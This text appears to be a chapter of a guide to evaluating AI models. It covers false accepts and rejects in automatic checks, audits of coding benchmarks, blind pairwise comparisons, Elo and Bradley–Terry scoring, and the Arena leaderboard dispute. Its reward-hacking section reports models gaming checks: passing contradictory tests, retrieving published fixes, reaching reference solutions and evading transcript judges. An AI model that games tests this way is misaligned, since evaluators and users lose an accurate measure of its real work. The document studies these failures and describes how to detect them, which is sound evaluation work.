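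When a success rate is near 0% or 100%, the simple formula for a confidence interval can give limits below 0% or above 100%. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which avoids this. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of their 642 tasks, and its Wilson interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

### Correcting for false accepts and false rejects

All of these calculations assume that a pass means a right answer. A false accept is a wrong answer that the check passes, and a false reject is a good answer that it fails. Let T be the true share of right answers, a the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and r the share of right answers that it fails. The observed pass rate O is then:

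O = T × (1 − r) + (1 − T) × a

Solving for T gives:

T = (O − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose the check passes 60% of all answers, and it passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. The share of answers that are actually right is then (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. Among 1,000 answers, about 533 are right, and about 507 of those pass. The other 467 are wrong, and about 93 of those pass, for a total of 600 passes.

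The denominator, 1 − r − a, is the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity for a single test its discriminative power. If the gap is zero, right and wrong answers pass equally often and the score contains no information. If it is small, the correction magnifies any error in a or r.

To estimate these rates, the evaluator can draw 100 passes and 100 failures at random and have people judge each answer without seeing the verdict of the check. Suppose they find that 16 of the passes are wrong and 7 of the failures are right. The true rate follows directly:

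0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.07 = 0.532

Based on the sample, the check passes about 21% of wrong answers (the false accept rate) and fails about 5% of correct ones (the false reject rate). The false accept rate is different from the share of passed answers that are wrong, which is 16%. The correction also adds uncertainty. With 500 tasks and 200 reviewed answers, the 95% interval around 53% runs from about 47% to 59%.

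Each model needs its own sample. Suppose a second model passes 66% of the time, but has learned to write wrong answers that the check passes 40% of the time. With the same 5% of false rejects, its true rate is (0.66 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 47%, so it is worse than the first model despite its higher score. The sample should also cover many tasks, because a faulty check tends to make the same mistake on every attempt at a task.

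Evaluators more often find false rejects by chance than by looking for them, and they often mistake them for model errors at first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its checks, including 24 false rejects and two false accepts. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The imbalance may partly arise because people are more likely to investigate a failure than a pass.

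### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Two widely used programming benchmarks show how large these errors can be. SWE-bench takes real problems from public software projects and checks a model's fix with the tests that came with the original human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for this version in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% the tests checked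 behaviour that the description did not mention. The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen problems that models failed.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions had been in the models' training data. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem, while another model judged how much they revealed. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. This test can show that a model has seen a problem, but a model that reveals nothing may still have seen it.

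Contamination can also hide a faulty check, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet an unstated requirement that a better programmer would miss. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that was missing from the description but appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

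### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
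- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The tasks had four kinds of faults. Overly strict tests required a particular implementation. Underspecified prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced. Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass. Misleading prompts pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder described one such task, in which the instruction specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

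The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The audit could also have missed faults among the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Models can also pass broken tasks. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the best model's 80.3% score must have come from tasks the agents considered broken, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the fix.

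Overly strict tests and missing requirements can be recognised from the results, because several strong models fail the same task with similar answers and a larger thinking budget does not help. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose instructions they had repaired. Every configuration they tried had failed the same 18 tasks before the repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. Tests with low coverage do not produce this pattern, because they let wrong answers pass. One way to find such tests is to run several passing solutions on new inputs and investigate any differences in their outputs.

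Repairing tasks takes a long time. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs only changed grading files, often to stop irrelevant tests from running. Language models can help find faulty tasks, but they miss some and flag others that are fine. Dan and colleagues' automated audits flagged 200 tasks in their last round, and 43 of these needed no change. *SpecGuard* (2026), a tool for finding conflicts between instructions and tests, detected them correctly in 1,301 of 2,094 runs.

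Other benchmarks have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection, have tests that reject a reasonable fix. The researchers ran each fix to confirm that the tests rejected it, but language models judged whether the fix was reasonable.

### Reward hacking of checks

Successful reward hacks are also false accepts, but unlike ordinary ones, they result from the model's behaviour, so their number can grow as models change. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased reward hacking by at least 32%. Goodhart's law would predict this increase in a model trained on checks.

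In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports on looking for cheating by OpenAI's o3 in ordinary software tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has AI judges decide whether the model took them. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the software company Cursor, Jain examined successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro for signs that the model had retrieved the published fix. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects these and other results, including a later one from METR.

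| Source | Tasks | Model | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | HCAST, software tasks | o3 | 0.7% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues | Short problems with one altered test | GPT-5 | 2.9% of tasks |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench problems with one altered test | GPT-5 | 76% of tasks |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% of judgments |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% of judgments |
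| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro with open access | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% of successful runs |
| METR, in Rogero | Early version of MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% of attempts |

The rates have different denominators and should not be ranked. METR's figure for MirrorCode counts all attempts to cheat, while Jain's counts only successful ones. The altered tests also leave a model no honest way to pass, so they measure how it behaves when stuck rather than how often it cheats in normal work. Rates can also vary greatly for a single model. METR found that o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. It suggested that RE-Bench's visible scoring code, the difficulty of the tasks and differences in scaffolding might help explain the gap.

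More capable models do not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Rogero notes that Jain mostly found more cheating by more capable models, except in the GPT family, and that Zhong and colleagues mostly found the same, except in the Claude family, while more capable models cheated less on another benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that anyone reporting a rate of cheating state what they counted, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided that a run was a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

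The clearest sign of reward hacking in an evaluator's own data is a gain on one benchmark that doesn't appear on others. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend without similar gains elsewhere. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin write that this made them suspect reward hacking. They found and closed a way for the model to reach the reference solution, then found further problems.

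### Hidden tests, fresh tasks and transcripts

Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write code just to pass them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues on altered SWE-bench problems, hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original problems, because a programmer can legitimately learn from tests. Letting the model read the tests but not edit them preserved those scores and prevented some of the cheating. Hidden tests are less useful for detecting hacks afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025), another reward-hacking benchmark, found that adding them improved detection only slightly.

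Hiding the tests does not stop a model from looking up the solution. Dan and colleagues found that a model had copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site that hosted the solutions. They now restrict network access during the attempt and run the finished code on a clean copy of the system. They acknowledge that neither measure stops a model from using solutions it memorised in training.

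To check for contamination, an evaluator needs fresh tasks that are newer than the model's training data or come from private sources. A much higher score on old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty suggests contamination. Good private tasks are expensive, however. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, so the solutions are not on the public internet, but it contains only ten tasks. Its 640 recorded attempts cannot make up for having so few tasks. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved others, the standard error of the leading score, 38.8%, would be about 15 points. Fresh tasks also become stale once people publish them, and their checks can be as faulty as those of older tasks.

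Telling a model not to cheat has inconsistent effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions, but on the larger SWE-bench problems a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and report a faulty task lowered the rate on those larger problems to 9%. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning reduced reward hacking by about 6 points on average.

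Some hacks show up only in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. Reading every transcript takes too long, so evaluators usually have an AI judge select the suspicious ones. Shetty and Jain (2025) apply such a judge to code that has already passed their tests, because that is where false accepts are. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI judges caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on larger ones. METR found that some judges also raise many false alarms, so people have to confirm the results.

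METR compared its AI judge with the simpler method of inspecting unusually high scores. The judge found four hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the inspection found three, with two in common, so together they found five. The capture-recapture method from the CreativePreferences study can roughly estimate how many both missed. It gives a total of 4 × 3 / 2, or six hacks, which leaves one unfound. The numbers are tiny, and hacks that are hard for one method to find may be hard for the other too, so the real total could be higher. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the search by planting traps in 89 tasks and automatically detecting when a model uses one, but it cannot detect hacks that its designers did not plant.

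### How to score a detected hack

An evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat a run that passed by a hack. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the score is meant to show how often the model does the intended work. Removing it can inflate the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it could not otherwise solve. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see how much the result depends on such decisions.

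A model's score can depend almost entirely on the scoring rules. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

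## Running a blind comparison between two models

To find out whether customers would rather receive letters drafted by model A or model B, the evaluator has to show people letters from both without saying which model wrote which, because an automatic check cannot settle the question. The best-known public comparison of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where visitors have voted on unnamed models since 2023. A company can run a much smaller test and have more control over it, but it has to make the same decisions.

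### Prompts and settings

The prompts should represent the use the claim is about. A random draw from real requests does this best, because people who pick prompts by hand tend to choose interesting ones. If the product has no users yet, or if rare requests matter more than common ones, the evaluator can write prompts for each type of request and report the results for each type separately.

The mix of prompts can decide the result. On Showdown, a public leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, 12.4% of prompts are about coding and 4.0% are about reasoning. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares Claude models with and without extended thinking. Thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give the thinking versions an overall advantage. A company whose requests are mostly difficult would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking. *Who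 Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of single leaderboard scores, based on an analysis of Arena's data.

The evaluator also has to fix and report each model's settings, as with an automatic check. Running both models at their default effort tests what most users get, and running them at their highest effort tests what they can do when cost hardly matters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists many models with their effort level in the name, such as "gpt-6-astra-max". The system instructions should match those of the product. Scale AI used each model's raw output, and o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists. Voters like formatting, so these two ranked lower than they might have in a product that asks for it.

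The evaluator should take one answer per prompt from each model and keep it even if it is bad. If the evaluator replaced bad answers, the results would reflect the evaluator's judgment as well as the models' performance.

### Hiding the models' identities

A model may name itself or its developer in its answer, so hiding the names on the screen may not keep the comparison blind. The evaluator can search the answers for such names before anyone votes. Arena discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. These make up less than 4% of the total.

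Waiting time can also bias a blind comparison of reasoning models. If one answer starts after two seconds and the other after a minute, an experienced rater can guess which model thought longer. Scale AI found that its voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But the slower models may have written better answers. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second place to seventh, though the adjustment may also have removed some of the credit it earned for better answers.

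Other evidence on response delay is mixed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users gave no detectable credit for extra waiting when they voted on answers they had watched being written, but judged answers more harshly when the whole text appeared at once. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people could take a modest delay as a sign of thoughtfulness, but a very long one risked looking inefficient.

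The safest course is to remove the difference in response time by generating all answers in advance, then displaying each pair at the same moment and the same readable pace. The votes will then not measure whether users would put up with the wait. *Worth the Wait?* also found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions, which votes don't measure either, so the evaluator should report response times next to the win rate.

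A model's chain of thought can also reveal its identity. Some products show the reasoning in full, some show a summary and others hide it. A rater who sees two pages of reasoning beside one answer and three lines beside the other can soon tell the models apart. The evaluator can hide the reasoning for both models if the comparison is only about their answers. If users will read the reasoning and rely on it, the evaluator can show it as each product would, but this weakens the blinding and compares products rather than models. A summary may also omit or correct mistakes in the original reasoning, so raters' votes will partly reflect how it was summarized.

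Each model should appear on the left for half of the prompts, in random order. In one kind of Arena vote, introduced in 2026, voters favoured the model on the left, and Arena now corrects for this statistically. Randomising the sides prevents this bias from favouring either model, but the bias still shrinks the measured difference between them. If 10% of votes always go to the model on the left and 64% of the rest go to model A, model A's win rate will be 62.6%.

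At the end, the evaluator can ask raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the comparison was not blind.

### The question and the buttons

Evaluators can ask raters for an overall preference ("Which answer would you rather receive?") or a narrower judgment ("Which answer has fewer mistakes?"). The narrower judgment is easier to interpret, but raters may be unable to tell. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), people compared models on several qualities. Only 10% of the answers about the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. With 65% ties, 500 comparisons would yield only 175 decisive votes. It therefore makes sense to ask the overall question first and add narrower ones only where they bear on the claim.

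Forcing raters to choose yields a preference from every comparison, but the choice is nearly random when two answers are equally good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Arena addresses this by offering four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Separating the last two is useful because a company would not want to deploy either model if most votes were "both are bad".

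Draws often result from the choice of prompt. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes in which roughly 30–40% were draws. Most rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, but in the largest set, models with similar ratings drew hardly more often than others. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%. An evaluator who gets many draws should therefore check whether the prompts were too easy before concluding that the models are equal.

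The evaluator should publish how many votes each button received, since how ties are counted can change a win rate by several points. The coding of public datasets needs checking too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a vote of "both bad" with the same value as a loss, which would count against whichever model comes first in the pair.

### Choosing the raters

The person who wrote a request is often the best rater of the responses, because nobody else knows exactly what they wanted. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, compared users' votes with the choices of three experts on 100 examples. Excluding ties, users and experts agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper treats users' votes as personal preferences, so users who disagreed with the experts were not necessarily wrong.

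Experts are worth paying for when ordinary readers would miss a serious error. A customer can judge whether a letter is polite, but may not notice that a data analysis uses the wrong statistical test. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that votes on the site of that name agreed well with expert ratings, but errors may have become harder for non-experts to spot since then. If both groups' judgments matter, the evaluator can have users choose between the answers and experts look for errors, then report the two results separately.

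With a budget of 600 votes, the evaluator could show 600 pairs to one rater each or 200 pairs to three raters each. More pairs give a better estimate across all requests, while more raters per pair show how much people disagree. A good compromise is to show 500 pairs to one rater each, then show 50 of those pairs to two more raters. All the votes should come from the same period, because *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that raters' standards rise over time.

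### The win rate and its confidence interval

Suppose raters prefer model A in 320 of 500 decisive votes, so its win rate is 64%. Count each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as 0. If the true probability of a vote for A is p, one vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

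0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500) = 0.64 ± 0.042

The interval is about ±4 points, from 59.8% to 68.2%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for win rates too, but here that interval is almost the same, from 59.7% to 68.1%.

The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes, not for unrepresentative prompts or a rater who recognised one of the models.

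### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo points

A win rate depends on the opponent, so it is awkward for ranking many models. The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving each model a strength score, β. The probability that raters prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

This means that the odds of a win, P / (1 − P), equal e^(βA − βB). Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On that scale:

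Difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point difference on the Elo scale, because the odds are 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, and 400 × log₁₀ 1.78 is 100. The interval from 59.7% to 68.1% becomes 68 to 132 points. With only two models, the conversion adds no information beyond the win rate.

With three or more models, the scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each gap is 100 points, so A leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time. To find the scores, a program searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With those values, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

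Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so each leaderboard fixes one model's score at an arbitrary value. Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick to 1,000, while an Arena analysis from 2025 set an older model, Mixtral, to 1,114. A score of 1,100 on one site therefore cannot be compared with 1,100 on the other.

The original Elo system instead updates the scores after every vote:

New score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

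Elo counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If K, the factor that scales each rating change, is 32, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. The final scores depend on K and on the order of the votes. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Chatbot Arena used to rank models this way. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model does not change between votes. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Elo's predictions were typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than those of the other three systems, which included a version of Bradley–Terry.

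One score per model can also be too simple. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena's overall order is robust, but that the implied odds between two versions of the same model are too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the implied win rate is 64%, the actual rate would be about 65%. To find out whether a new version beats the old one, a developer should compare the two directly.

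### How many votes to collect

The number of votes depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose model A's true win rate is 55%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50%. This chance is the test's power. At the 5% level, the observed rate has to exceed 50% by 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold:

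0.05 = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / √n

Detecting a 55% preference for one model takes about 780 independent votes, excluding ties. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a 52.5% preference takes about 3,140 votes, while about 100 are enough to detect 64%. If 35% of raters choose a tie, the evaluator needs 1,200 comparisons to get 780 decisive votes. The evaluator should also set the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks significant makes a false finding more likely.

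*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies a similar calculation to pairs of Arena models, at 90% power. The median pair needed only 26 decisive votes, but pairs within 10 points of an even split typically needed about 500. The study covers only pairs with many votes, and these tend to differ clearly, so the median makes the task look easier than it is. Two recent versions of a leading model are more likely to be among the close pairs.

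### Votes that are not independent

Votes from one person tend to resemble each other. A rater who dislikes long answers will vote against the wordier model again and again, so the twentieth vote adds less information than the first. If each rater casts m votes, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 500 votes come from 25 raters with 20 votes each, and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 500 votes are then equivalent to about 172 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±4 to ±7 points. Repeated prompts have a similar effect. If ten people compare the same two letters and one letter has the wrong date, their ten votes may all reflect that one mistake.

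*CoArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for AI agents, accounts for people who vote more than once by grouping votes by person when it calculates confidence intervals. It publishes no interval if there are too few people to calculate one. In a small test, the evaluator can draw raters at random with replacement, keeping all of each rater's votes, and recalculate the win rate for each draw. The spread of these win rates gives the interval.

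LMArena (2025) found that about 30% of votes on Arena were follow-ups in the same conversation, and one conversation included at least 118 votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* still found that dependence between votes had a negligible effect on its results for pairs of models. That is plausible on a site with so many visitors, since few of them see the same two models repeatedly, but it would be a poor assumption for a panel of 25 people.

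### Agreement between raters

When two people judge the same pairs, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. The table shows invented results for two raters and 100 pairs.

| | Second rater prefers A | Second rater prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater prefers A | 44 | 16 | 60 |
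| First rater prefers B | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 44 + 24, or 68%. Each prefers A 60% of the time, so if they chose independently, they would both pick A in 36% of cases and both pick B in 16%, which makes 52% by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33

Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most when one model is far ahead. Two raters who each picked A at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, but their kappa would be 0. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), human experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.6, compared with 0.36 for the experts and users in *Search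 Arena*.

Low agreement has two main causes. The first is noise, which arises when raters are careless, the question is vague or the answers are nearly equal. Noise pulls the win rate towards 50%, and clearer instructions or more votes can help. The second is a real difference in taste. If 80% of lawyers prefer A and 80% of their clients prefer B, an equal mix of the two gives a win rate of 50%, which describes neither group, however many people vote. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found substantial differences of this kind between groups of Arena voters.

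To tell whether raters disagree because of noise or taste, the evaluator can show them some of the same pairs a week later with the sides swapped. Raters who contradict their earlier choices are a sign of noise. If they repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, the cause is probably taste, and the evaluator should report the results separately for each group of raters.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

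Visitors to Arena choose the prompts, and the site picks two models to answer each one. After each vote, the site reveals the models' names and picks two new models for the next question. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes count towards the ranking only if the names were hidden, so votes on models that a visitor picked by name do not affect the ranking.

The site filters votes before it calculates scores. It limits how often the same prompt can count. This limit, which it tightened in July 2025, removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model that corrects for the answers' position, style and length. It gives less weight to votes involving frequently shown models so that these models do not dominate the calculation.

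Arena converts each score's confidence interval into a range of possible ranks. Suppose models A, B and C have intervals of 1,490–1,510, 1,480–1,496 and 1,463–1,477. The first two overlap, so A and B could each be first or second, while C can only be third. Checking for overlap is a cautious way to compare a single pair of models. If two scores each have a margin of ±10 points and independent errors, the margin on their difference is ±14, so a gap of 16 points is significant even though the intervals overlap. But a whole leaderboard involves many comparisons, and each is a chance for an error. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated stricter ranges for 45 models, which matched Arena's ranges for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

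Anyone can vote, and Arena's voters include students, developers, researchers and AI enthusiasts. In LMArena's data from spring and summer 2025, about a third of the prompts counted as hard, and slightly more than half were in English. The mix of prompts changes with the site's design. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of chats with a single model into blind comparisons, which have longer and harder prompts and more coding. It began counting these votes in May, so a model's score can change even if the model and people's tastes don't. According to Arena (2026), the site has also added rankings for agents and factual accuracy, and AI-estimated scores for new models.

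### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena, then called LMArena, of favouring a few large companies. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena has a financial interest too, since it sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

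Singh and colleagues complained mainly that developers could test many unreleased variants under code names and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories, which is possible even under an open policy because a large company has more variants to test.

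A developer who picks the best of many scores benefits partly from luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the chosen variant looks about 11 points better than it is. That matches LMArena's estimate of the advantage after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. New votes after the release gradually remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they put it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

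The second advantage lasts. If the variants really differ, the developer can release the one that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That reasoning holds if Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's users. Otherwise, Goodhart's law applies even though no model has trained on the votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that their confidence intervals overlapped, and the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. But a developer could exploit that noise by submitting several copies and keeping the highest score.

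The other complaint was that models were sampled unequally. On some days, models from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Overall, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also accused the paper of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute 29.7% of the data to models with downloadable weights and 8.9% to fully open-source ones, for a similar total of 38.6%.

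Unequal sampling gives some models more precise scores and gives their developers more prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The experiment is good evidence that models can be trained to do better on Arena's prompts, but it does not show how many places a developer would gain in the ranking.

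### Llama 4 and the new rules

The Llama 4 episode had already shown how a published score could mislead. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on LMArena's site, and the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a model that reached second place after 27 private tests. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site.

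LMArena then changed its rules in several steps. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants at once. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025 a "preliminary" label replaced it and covered any model tested anonymously before its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, also addresses the problem in the Llama 4 case. A developer who wants a score published at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score.

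The table compares the five recommendations by Singh and colleagues with Arena's current policy, as set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares these scores only with the developer, who can also withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
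| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

The new rules deal better with luck and mislabelled models than with selective testing, which Arena still allows. Outsiders may also find the ranking harder to audit, because Arena now promises to publish only portions of the data. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year.

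### Panels that represent a population

Arena's voters are self-selected, so their votes cannot show what the general public would prefer. A recruited panel can represent the public better. Petrova and colleagues, of the research company Prolific, recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom, who talked with 28 models. They weighted the results to match census data.

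Weighting votes to match the population can change the result considerably. Suppose 80% of a panel is under 40, and model A wins 70% of votes from that group and 45% from everyone else. Its win rate in the panel is 65%. If only 40% of the population is under 40, the weighted win rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%.

Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers record. It would not help if people who join paid panels use AI differently from others of the same age. An unweighted group can be far from representative of the public. Scale AI's voters, for example, have a median age of 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. Panel members may also not need the answer, whereas someone who visits Arena with a problem knows whether the answer solved it. For a tool that accountants will use, a small group of accountants working with their own files would be better than either a paid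 panel or Arena's visitors.

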